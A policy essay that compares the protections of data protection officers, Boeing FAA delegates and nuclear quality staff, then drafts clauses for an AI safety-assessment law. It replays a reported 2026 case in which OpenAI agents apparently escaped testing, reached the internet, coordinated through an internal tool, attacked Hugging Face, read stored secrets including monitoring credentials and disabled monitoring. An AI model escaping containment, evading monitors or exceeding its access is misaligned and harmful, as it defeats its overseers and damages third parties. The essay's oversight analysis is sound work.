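In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated whether companies and public bodies followed these rules. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, pooled the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities received more than 17,000 replies and found them encouraging overall, according to the EDPB's accompanying announcement, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

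The details are less comfortable. These are the figures for the median country:

| Respondents' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The officer receives instructions on how to do her tasks | 14% |
| The organisation follows her opinions "very well" | 54% |
| It always records its reasons when it rejects her advice | 35% |
| She drafts or carries out the risk assessments herself | 33% |
| She takes part in decisions about processing data | 17% |

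The GDPR forbids the instructions outright, but in eight countries more than a fifth of respondents reported them. The last two rows suggest that many officers have the kind of conflict the court described in the X-FAB case. In four countries, at least 30 per cent said that the officer was not expected to report to top management.

At most 4.35 per cent of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalised for her work. This could mean that the ban works or that most officers avoid conflict. One regulator pointed out that an officer may hesitate to criticise a company that could cut her budget. In the median country, fewer than half of the officers who had a budget managed it independently.

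Most of the replies came from organisations rather than officers, and some regulators were considering formal investigations based on the answers. A commentator quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the organisations had "an obvious incentive" to look compliant. On average, 47 per cent of the officers who replied said their organisation followed their opinions very well, compared with 61 per cent of organisations.

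An officer's position also depends on the country she works in. A regulator can fine a company up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on officers. But only ten of the authorities had taken action over these rules before the survey, and some cannot fine public bodies. Belgium's regulator made eight decisions on the subject between April 2020 and August 2023. In one, it fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit. An officer in a country where the regulator has never enforced the rules has no such local decision to show her managers, only the text of the GDPR.

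### Boeing engineers who act for the government

A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Boeing has held its current form of delegation since 2009. More than 1,000 Boeing employees, called unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report from February 2024. Boeing pays them, but while they do this work they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it.

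A unit member has more power than a data protection officer or a safety researcher. If she will not approve a part, her manager has to satisfy her or take the dispute to the FAA. Delegation is also practical, because the people who know most about a new aircraft usually work for its manufacturer.

The system failed on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but Boeing did not give the FAA the test result.

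The committee found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew important facts about the aircraft but did not pass them on. Others raised concerns inside Boeing but never told the FAA. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of these employees said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Their distance from the FAA probably made this worse. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with its specialists, but under the new system Boeing selected and managed them. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request.

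### The law against interference, and what followed

In December 2020 Congress made it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. Interference includes harassing or threatening unit members, or giving them other duties that conflict with the delegated work. Boeing must investigate reports of interference and tell the FAA what it finds. The FAA now approves each new unit member and assigns FAA safety advisers to them.

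Congress also ordered the expert panel's review, as Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. By then Boeing had moved administration of the unit away from its design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members. The panel thought these changes had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation.

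Pay was the main problem. Boeing managers could still punish a unit member through her salary or her place in line for furloughs. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A unit member's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, could also take part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. Some members said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns.

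The rules may also have had the side effect of making engineers more guarded. Some unit members and other engineers told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with each other, and some people regarded a heated technical argument as interference. Officers will probably learn about problems later if their colleagues are nervous about talking to them.

The panel also heard that the FAA was still undermining its own representatives. In some cases, Boeing and FAA managers had reached agreements that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing Boeing, without consulting either group. Unit members outside Boeing's two main sites near Seattle felt less supported, and the FAA was losing experienced staff.

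These findings come mostly from interviews, and the panel does not say how common each problem was. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees, which may have made them more guarded. The FAA still agreed with all 53 recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

The pressure continued in a later case. In September 2025 the FAA said that a Boeing employee had pushed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had decided did not comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The agency proposed fines of $3.1 million for this and hundreds of other violations. That is a small sum for Boeing, but the FAA can impose a stronger penalty by taking back the work it delegates. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and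 began to return limited authority only in September 2025.

### Nuclear plant staff

American nuclear plants need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose rules protect the quality assurance function rather than a single officer. Quality assurance staff must have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, and "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The same requirement would help an AI safety team facing a launch deadline, but AI companies have no such licence.

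In 1978 Congress gave nuclear workers a remedy for retaliation, but courts disagreed about whether it covered complaints made only inside the company. In 1984 one federal appeals court ruled against a quality inspector who had reported problems at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, because he had not gone to the government. Another appeals court ruled the same year that an inspector's internal reports were covered, because finding violations was part of his job. Congress settled the question in 1992 by expressly protecting employees who report violations to their employer. The first ruling would have left internal safety advocates unprotected for most of their work, because they mainly raise concerns with colleagues.

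A worker now has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. The standards of proof are the same as under SB 53. The department can order the company to reinstate the worker with back pay and damages. If the department has not made a final decision within a year, the worker can go to a federal court. The protection also covers contractors' employees.

The NRC also treats retaliation against nuclear workers as a violation of its own rules, so it can fine the plant or act against its licence. It can bar individual managers from licensed work for deliberate misconduct. Plant staff can take a concern straight to the NRC, which bases inspectors at every operating plant.

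These legal protections have had mixed results. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities in Connecticut, found that the Millstone plant was moving its entire core of hot fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, contrary to its licence. *Time* reported in a March 1996 cover story that the NRC had known of the practice for years. The protections were in force throughout, but they did little for Galatis while the regulator was not paying attention.

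Once the NRC did act, Millstone's owner had to listen. All three of the plant's reactors were out of service by the spring of 1996. That October the commission ordered the company to hire an independent organisation to oversee its handling of employees' concerns, and it considered the treatment of staff when deciding whether the reactors could restart. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did. The company's $2.1 million fine in 1997 was presumably small compared with years of lost electricity sales.

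The NRC can also intervene before anyone loses their job. In 2016 it wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, because reactor operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The utility had to explain how it would fix this.

It is hard to know how often the system prevents retaliation, because a manager who decides against firing an inspector leaves no record. Congress's auditors concluded in 1997 that the protections needed improvement, partly because cases took too long. Staff also depend on the commission's independence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

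### What would transfer to an AI developer

| Role | What the law gives the employee | Outside body | Its strongest power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer | Freedom from instructions and access to top management | National data protection regulator | Ban the use of data | The company decides whether the remaining risk is high |
| Boeing unit member | Power to approve or refuse on the FAA's behalf | FAA | Withhold certificates or end delegation | Boeing controls her pay |
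| Nuclear quality assurance staff | Independence from cost and schedule, and a remedy for retaliation | NRC | Suspend the plant's licence | Slow to act at Millstone |
| AI safety researcher in California | Protection for certain reports | State attorney general | Sue the developer | No control over a release |

A Boeing unit member's authority would be the hardest to give to a safety researcher at an AI developer. The FAA can delegate to her its power to approve an aircraft because Congress gave it that power, and the NRC had influence over Millstone because it controlled when the reactors restarted. No US agency licenses AI models. A developer could promise not to release a model without a safety researcher's signature, but it could also withdraw the promise.

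The data protection officer is a closer precedent. No regulator licenses a phone app before launch, but the GDPR gives the officer a protected job and lets a regulator stop the app from using people's data. The European AI Office is in a similar position, because the Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model that didn't need its approval before release. An AI safety officer in Europe could therefore contact a fairly strong regulator, while one in California would have an attorney general who must persuade a judge.

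Germany's rule on just cause could work in either place. Under it, OpenAI would have had to show a court that Korbak had done something serious enough to justify immediate dismissal. The company might have succeeded, since the rule does not protect someone who leaks secrets. Companies would probably object less if the rule covered a few named officers rather than the whole safety team, although Boeing has managed with more than 1,000 unit members.

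Prior consultation would need to be faster. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, which is almost as long as the 60 days between Anthropic's two most recent Opus releases. An AI regulator could keep up more easily if the developer had to consult it before training. It would also need a way to check a claim that the remaining risk was low. Letting the safety officer refer a disputed assessment directly to the regulator would help.

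The government could also place inspectors at AI companies, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, they would not depend on the company's invitation. But Millstone had inspectors too, and they had not stopped the refuelling practice.

None of these laws fully protects an employee's pay. This would matter even more at an AI developer, where a cautious officer could keep her job and salary but receive fewer new shares than her colleagues. After Boeing changed its unit members' reporting lines, some of them still reported to their old supervisors. Anyone checking whether an AI developer's safety officer is protected should ask who decided the officer's last bonus and share grant, and whether that person was also responsible for launching a model.

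## Drafting an assessment duty that gives safety staff outside leverage

A law can give a safety researcher at a private AI developer some of the leverage that a biologist has at a federal dam-building agency. The seven clauses below would provide most of that leverage if they apply before a large training run and before employees use a model. Some adapt existing laws or published proposals. The others, marked in the table, are original suggestions, as is the combination.

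| Clause | What it replaces at an agency | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A named assessor signs a written finding | The biologist's signed specialist report | Original suggestion, modelled on insurance |
| The decision-maker replies in writing before going ahead | The old duty to answer opposing views | Adapted from US transport safety law |
| A regulator gets the full record, and the public gets a summary that notes unresolved dissent | The administrative record and the impact statement | Adapted from Selbst's account of impact assessments and from US drug reviews |
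| Work waits until the company has filed | The rule that a statement accompanies the proposal | Original suggestion |
| Evaluators may interview staff, and the company may not punish staff for it | Comments from other agencies | METR's call for interviews, with protection borrowed from workplace safety law |
| The company must justify dismissing an assessor soon after a finding | Tenure | Existing whistleblower laws, with a longer period |
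| Somebody outside the company can enforce all this | Judicial review | Existing laws, plus a limited private suit as an original suggestion |

### A finding with a name on it

For each training run or model, the company would appoint an assessor from its safety staff. She would write down which harms she thinks are reasonably foreseeable, what evidence she has, what she could not test and what she would change. She would then sign the finding, and nobody could edit it. A colleague who disagreed could attach a separate page.

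State rules already impose a similar duty on American insurers, which must appoint an actuary to sign an opinion on whether they have set aside enough money to pay claims. Requiring a safety researcher's signature would put her in the biologist's bargaining position, because her manager could not get a reassuring finding from her unless she believed it. The manager could appoint someone more agreeable next time, so the regulator should be able to reject an appointment, as the FAA can with Boeing's unit members.

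The finding should cover more than catastrophes. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, imagines a model that gives excellent advice on building conventional explosives for a terrorist attack. The bill probably would not have protected an employee who reported this, and the final law's list of catastrophic risks seems to leave the same gap. LawAI prefers the wording in an Illinois statute, which protects workers who believe in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

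If an assessor earns $400,000 a year and spends two days writing a finding, the company pays only about $3,200 for her time. She takes the larger risk, because her name is on the document and she could be blamed if something she left out goes wrong. She might list every conceivable harm to protect herself, and her manager would then learn little from it. Exempting honest mistakes from personal liability would help. A legislature could instead let the whole safety team sign, so that no one person is exposed, but a manager can more easily weaken a group's text.

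### A reply before the work goes ahead

When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to answer in writing and must give reasons for refusing. An AI developer that releases a model every 60 days needs a shorter deadline, perhaps five working days.

The bill also has to require a reply from the right person. According to DT Next's copy of a New York Times article, OpenAI employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. A law requiring the chief executive's signature might therefore have produced a reply from someone who had not made the decision. It would be better to require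 the reply from whoever can authorise the change, with a copy to the board's safety committee.

An executive can tell two employees by email that tests must move quickly to meet a release date. He may hesitate to sign the same sentence if a regulator will read it, and he might prefer to pay for more monitoring. If he has a good reason to refuse, his reply puts it on record, though a prosecutor can later use that reply against the company. A less demanding rule would only require the board's committee to discuss the finding and record its response in the minutes, but the committee might not meet until after the launch.

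### Reports written to satisfy lawyers

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how American employers responded to civil rights laws that did not spell out what compliance meant. They set up equal opportunity offices, policies and complaint procedures, which could exist alongside a good deal of discrimination. Judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Ari Waldman, a privacy scholar, argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that the same thing has happened to privacy rules, with companies producing assessments and paper trails that mostly protect them from liability. Both are examples of symbolic compliance, in which an organisation shows visible signs of obeying the law without changing much of what it does.

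The same could easily happen to a safety finding. The company's lawyers would write a template, and the assessor's warning that nobody is watching the model would become "opportunities exist to enhance monitoring". A judge who later saw 40 signed findings and 40 polite replies might conclude that the company took safety seriously.

Companies also have a reason to involve their lawyers. California's attorney general cites OpenAI's own report in his lawsuit, according to the Associated Press, which says that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites an OpenAI research paper that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Lawyers who read the complaint may advise other developers to publish less.

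Selbst thinks firms also need their own reasons to act in good faith, because they have so much discretion over their assessments. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* suggests asking open-ended questions to make empty answers harder to write. Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms uses yes-or-no questions and drop-down menus, so it can only find problems that its designers anticipated. Selbst mentions a satirical paper that applied audit frameworks to an algorithm for choosing which elderly people to turn into food, and certified it as fair, accountable and transparent.

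An assessor should therefore have to answer questions such as "What would you test if you had three more weeks?" Her written answers would be harder for regulators to compare between companies than ticked boxes, so the finding should also include a few standard facts, such as how many days she had with the model and what share of its test runs anyone monitored.

The bill should state that a complete filing is no evidence that a risk was acceptable, which would stop judges from making the mistake Edelman described. The regulator could telephone a random sample of assessors each quarter and ask whether the filed record matches what they think. To reward candour, the law could reduce the penalty for a danger that the company had disclosed and was fixing on schedule. (Without the second condition, a company could buy a discount by listing everything that might go wrong.)

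Some companies would still file documents with no substance. Those would help an overruled researcher mainly if the regulator noticed that one company's assessors never disagreed and asked them why.

### A full record for the regulator and a summary for the public

Selbst contrasts NEPA's public drafts and comments with European data protection law, which lets companies work through an assessment with a regulator without necessarily publishing it. He points out that companies will write more vaguely if competitors and the public can read the result, but that a regulator who works in private is easier for the industry to capture.

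The experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 put more weight on openness, an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They wanted developers to disclose their assessments of a model's capabilities and risks before deployment, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

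A bill can use both methods. The company would send the regulator the finding, the reply and any attachments within one working day of the reply. Two weeks later it would publish a summary stating the subject of each recommendation, whether the company accepted it, and whether the assessor still disagreed. An entry might read: "An assessor recommended closer monitoring of a model during tests. The company declined. The assessor maintains her objection." The FDA's drug reviews already record disagreement in a similar way.

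An attacker can learn where the company is weak even from that entry, so the law could let the company delay it until it fixes the weakness, for up to 90 days. The full records are more dangerous because one office would hold descriptions of every developer's unsolved security problems. LawAI also warns that publishing details of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them, and recommends an office experienced in handling sensitive information.

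The company's own copy may not be safe either. Independent researchers told the Times they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. One security firm, Hacktron, said its break-in could have given it full access to OpenAI's Slack messages. Still, a second copy would give attackers another target, so the company could keep the most sensitive appendix in its offices and let the regulator's staff read it there.

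The regulator also needs enough staff to read the findings it receives. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape California's system for years, and hundreds of findings would add to that work. The regulator should start with findings that have unresolved dissent.

In a much cheaper version, the company would keep each record and file only its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would change if anybody edited the record. This costs almost nothing and makes later tampering detectable, but the regulator learns nothing until it has some other reason to ask for the record.

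### Making a company publish dissent

A company could challenge the summary under the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make people speak. The risk is considerable in California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the West Coast blocked the state from requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The state would have kept those assessments confidential, so even a confidential filing with a regulator does not by itself avoid the problem. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

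Both laws made companies express views about controversial speech. Since 1985, courts have been more lenient with rules that require companies to disclose plain facts about their own products or services. An AI law has a better chance of being upheld if it requires a company to report what happened, such as whether the assessor recommended live monitoring and whether the company agreed. Requiring the company to publish a statement that its model "poses an unacceptable risk" would be harder to defend, because the company may sincerely disagree.

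Findings about an agent's escape from a test environment are also legally safer than findings about what a chatbot tells its users, because those concern the content of speech. A challenger might still argue that a finding about pathogens is about information. The bill should say that its other clauses survive if a court strikes down the public summary requirement. Journalists would then lose their easiest way to learn of a dispute, but the regulator would keep the full record unless the court rejected that too.

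### A hold that the manager can end

The hold needs only one sentence in the bill:

> A developer may not begin a covered activity, or continue it for more than five working days after receiving a new finding, until the developer has filed the finding and a written reply to each recommendation.

The manager cannot go ahead without replying to the assessor, but she gains no power to delay a launch she dislikes. A manager in a hurry can reply and file the same afternoon, and repeated findings about the same problem would take him a few minutes each.

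If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 10 per cent, as assumed earlier, each day of delay costs about $19 million. A company that plans for the filing should lose nothing, but one that receives a finding just before a launch and takes a week to answer it could lose more than $130 million if the filing delays the release.

A longer hold would give the regulator time to read the record. Drug companies must normally wait 30 days after filing before they can start human trials of a new drug. The same wait before each release could cost OpenAI about $575 million, and it would take up half of a 60-day cycle. Constantin reports that House Democrats went further in October, asking OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. That pause might last for years, because OpenAI does not control when the oversight will arrive.

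If legislators think any hold is too much, they could let the company file within three days after going ahead. The executive would still have to write down his reasons, but he would be defending a decision he had already made.

### Interviews without a manager in the room

US workplace safety inspectors can question employees privately. An AI law could give the same power to officials from the regulator and to evaluators on California's new register. They could interview staff about any covered activity without telling a manager, and staff could approach them first. The company would publish a list of excluded subjects in advance, much as Anthropic did when it admitted METR. It could discipline someone for knowingly discussing an excluded subject, but not merely for speaking to an official or evaluator.

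Under this clause, OpenAI could not have fired Tomek Korbak over "the way I communicated with METR", the reason he says he was given, unless it could identify an excluded subject that he had knowingly discussed. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had violated its policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If so, OpenAI could still have dismissed them for their conduct outside that work.

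The evaluators also need protection. LawAI recommends that whistleblower laws cover contractors and unpaid advisers, because outside testers are well placed to notice new dangers. Without that coverage, a company could sue an evaluator for telling the regulator what an employee said.

Developers would worry, with some reason, about evaluators who learn one company's secrets and then work for its rival. Limiting private interviews to the regulator's own inspectors would reduce that risk, though the state would have to hire people who understand the work.

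#### Who should pay the evaluators

A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can switch to a more lenient one the next year. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central pool and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their emissions.

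An AI regulator could collect fees from developers and assign the evaluators itself. The evidence applies only partly to AI, because a second inspector can remeasure smoke more easily than he can reassess whether monitoring is adequate. Qualified AI evaluators are also scarce, and random assignment might send a biosecurity group to inspect a hacking test, so the regulator could instead draw from a short list of suitable evaluators. If a legislature won't fund a pool, it can at least forbid pay that depends on the result, as the Massachusetts proposal does, and limit how many years in a row an evaluator may work for the same company.

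### Reasons for dismissing an assessor

If the company dismissed an assessor within a year after she signed a finding or gave an interview, it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had a legitimate reason. It would also have to give her the reason in writing. Mikita Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to him with its specific concerns and predicted that it would not, but this clause would require it to do so.

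California's Labor Code already presumes retaliation after a protected report, but only for 90 days, so a company could avoid the presumption by waiting longer to retaliate. If the two OpenAI employees had made such a report on 4 May, the presumption would have ended on 2 August, before OpenAI published its account of the attack. German data protection officers keep their protection for a year after they leave the role, which is a more realistic period.

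The law should also say that no contract can waive these rights. LawAI suggests language from a federal securities statute, which bars waiver by any "agreement, policy form, or condition of employment," including an advance agreement to take disputes to private arbitration. Without the arbitration provision, an assessor's case might never reach a judge who could apply the presumption in her favor. The protection should also cover share grants and bonuses, because Boeing's experience suggests that a manager who can't fire someone may cut her pay instead.

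The drawback is that a company may take longer to remove an assessor who leaks secrets or does poor work. It could suspend her access immediately and keep paying her, with her shares still vesting, until it proved its case.

Financial reporting offers a less demanding alternative. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the old one, who can say publicly whether the company's account is right. A similar rule could require an AI developer to notify the regulator within four working days of an assessor's departure and describe any unresolved findings. The assessor could then add her own letter. The regulator would know that she had left and could call her, though she would not get her job back.

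### Three ways to enforce the duty

| | Who decides to act | Likely speed | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general's lawsuit | One elected official | Months | Penalties and court orders | Usually comes after the harm |
| Regulator's order | Agency officials | Days or weeks | Conditions on tests or a pause | Needs expertise and can become political |
| Limited private suit | A resident or nonprofit | 30 days' notice, then the court's timetable | Release of missing documents | Cannot correct a bad judgement |

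California's attorney general sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which was fairly quick for such an office but still took about two release cycles. Other states started from a similar lack of information. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that Alabama had subpoenaed the company by late August, and a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from it (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A duty to file findings would have given these offices documents to work from on the first day.

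Attorneys general value internal warnings. Florida's earlier lawsuit accuses OpenAI of suppressing them (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After the Hugging Face attack, California asked anyone with information about similar incidents to contact the state (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). But a rule that automatically sends an employee's finding to the state is more useful to her than an invitation to come forward.

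Only a regulator's order is likely to arrive while a test is still running. It could require live monitoring or a 14-day pause, with a judge's approval needed for any extension to protect the company from an official with a grudge. No US regulator has this power over AI models now, so a legislature would have to create it and pay for technical staff. Until then, the cheapest substitute is to let anyone petition the attorney general and require an answer with reasons within 30 days.

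The private suit would cover only whether the company filed what the law required. A resident or nonprofit could bring it in state court after giving 30 days' notice. The judge could order the company to file and to pause the work until it did, but could not award damages or decide whether the assessor was right. This resembles a NEPA case, in which a court can demand a proper document without choosing the outcome. A company could end a frivolous suit by showing the filing.

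Outsiders cannot sue over a finding they have never heard of, so the law should make companies number their findings in order. If the public list jumps from 14 to 16, anybody can ask about 15. The assessor should also be able to sue if the company refuses to file her finding.

If a legislature can choose only one enforcer, it should choose the regulator and let it issue orders, because the attorney general and private groups would rarely affect a decision in time. If it can include all three, the attorney general could seek penalties for false filings and private groups could look for missing ones.

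### Replaying the OpenAI warnings

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring sent their emails "months before" the company's models went rogue, according to the Times. The exact dates are not public. The replay makes these assumptions:

- The employees send their warning on Monday 4 May 2026, and one of them is the assessor.
- Each version of the law covers tests of unreleased models.
- The executives are free to refuse, as they reportedly did.
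- Under the first two versions, the company has 30 days to publish an assessment that it writes itself. Under the second, the regulator also receives the full assessment, including the warning, but has no power to stop a test.
- The regulator takes two weeks to read a filing.
- Everything else happens on the reported dates unless somebody changes the tests.

| Date | What happened or is assumed | Publication only | Publication and a regulator's copy | Full set |
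|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Two employees warn executives (assumed date) | Executives refuse | Executives refuse | The assessor signs a finding |
| 11 May | | | | An executive refuses in writing |
| 12 May | | | | The company files the full record |
| 26 May | Models reach the internet, and an internal team notices | | | The regulator finishes reading, and the company publishes a summary that notes the dissent |
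| 27 May–5 June | | | | Evaluators interview staff |
| 3 June | | The company publishes a general statement | The company publishes the statement and files the full assessment | |
| 12 June | | | | The regulator orders live monitoring |
| 17 June | | | The regulator asks about the warning | |
| 27 June | On-call staff see an alert and let the evaluation continue | No change | No change | Staff must stop the test unless they can explain the alert |
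| 1 July | | | The company says its monitoring is adequate | |
| 9 July | An agent tries to escape its test environment | No change | No change | Someone is watching and can stop it |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead | The attack is less likely |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The warning stays secret | The state already has the warning | The public already knows of a dispute |

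The May date for internet access comes from OpenAI's technical report, as described in Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The July dates come from Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which attributes them partly to unnamed sources. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

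#### Publication only

The published statement would probably have been reassuring. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Such a statement would have given an outsider no reason to ask about monitoring. Requiring the summary to mention unresolved dissent might be the bill's most useful provision relative to the burden it imposes. With that requirement, a reporter could have started asking in early June, more than five weeks before the attack.

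#### Publication with a regulator's copy

The regulator would have known about the warning by 17 June and received the company's answer on 1 July, ten days before the attack. The regulator might have persuaded a nervous executive to pay for more monitoring. Otherwise it could only have passed the file to the attorney general. If he had then taken 118 days to sue, as he did after OpenAI's disclosure, he would have had strong evidence in the file but would not have reached court until 27 October, more than three months after the attack.

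#### The full set

The regulator's order would have arrived 29 days before the attack, and its content would have been fairly obvious. Metz and Stone report that the models in the test lacked systems to review and block risky actions automatically. The evaluators might also have learned from the internal team that models had reached the internet on 26 May, which would have given them evidence of an escape rather than just a general concern about monitoring.

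OpenAI has since offered some evidence that better monitoring could have helped. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. That would have been enough time to stop the agents, which did much of their work on Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours. But OpenAI designed the monitors after the attack and tested them on that same attack, so they might have done worse in July.

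The timetable also depends on the regulator acting quickly. If the regulator had taken the eight weeks that European data protection law allows for a consultation, its order would have arrived on 7 July, leaving OpenAI two days to install live monitoring before the agent's reported attempt to escape.

### Where the full version might have failed

If the executive had described the existing monitoring in detail in his written reply and promised to review it in August, a regulator without experienced staff might have accepted the reply.

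People inside OpenAI also knew different parts of the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that staff noticed and blocked the unauthorised access in May, but the agents then found other ways out. In early July, a piece of internal software failed because so many agents were using it as a message board. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. If the two employees had not known this either, their finding would have been vaguer than the table suggests, and the evaluators would have needed to interview the right team.

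On 27 June, the monitoring worked, but people misjudged what it showed. An order to stop the test unless staff could explain the alert would have helped. Even so, a tired engineer might have accepted a bad explanation, or stopped one evaluation while similar agents continued in another.

The agents could have attacked the monitoring. Sabin reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Satter and colleagues' sources mention earlier tests in which somebody or something had disconnected the monitoring. An order to monitor the models therefore depends on the models being unable to disable the monitoring.

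A rough calculation combines these doubts. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the executive improves the monitoring rather than sign a refusal and, if he refuses, a one in three chance that the regulator orders better monitoring in time. Monitoring then improves in about 56 per cent of cases. If the improved monitoring stops the attack half of the time, the full set of clauses prevents the attack in about 28 per cent of cases. All of these inputs are guesses, but making the monitoring more effective would help as much as the same proportional increase in the chance that anyone installs it.

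### Checklist for a draft bill

1. Does the duty apply before training and internal testing, or only before release?
2. Who signs the finding, and can a manager edit it or replace her?
3. Does the person who can authorise the change have to answer each recommendation in writing before going ahead?
4. Does a regulator receive the finding itself, or a summary that the company wrote?
5. Will the public learn that an assessor still disagrees, in wording factual enough to survive a free-speech challenge?
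6. Can staff talk to evaluators without a manager's knowledge, and does the company publish the excluded subjects in advance?
7. Who chooses and pays the evaluators?
8. How long after a finding must the company justify a dismissal, and does the rule cover pay, shares and arbitration clauses?
9. Can anyone order a change within a month, and what can outsiders do if that person refuses to act?
10. If the bill had been in force on 4 May 2026, what would OpenAI have had to do differently by 11 July?
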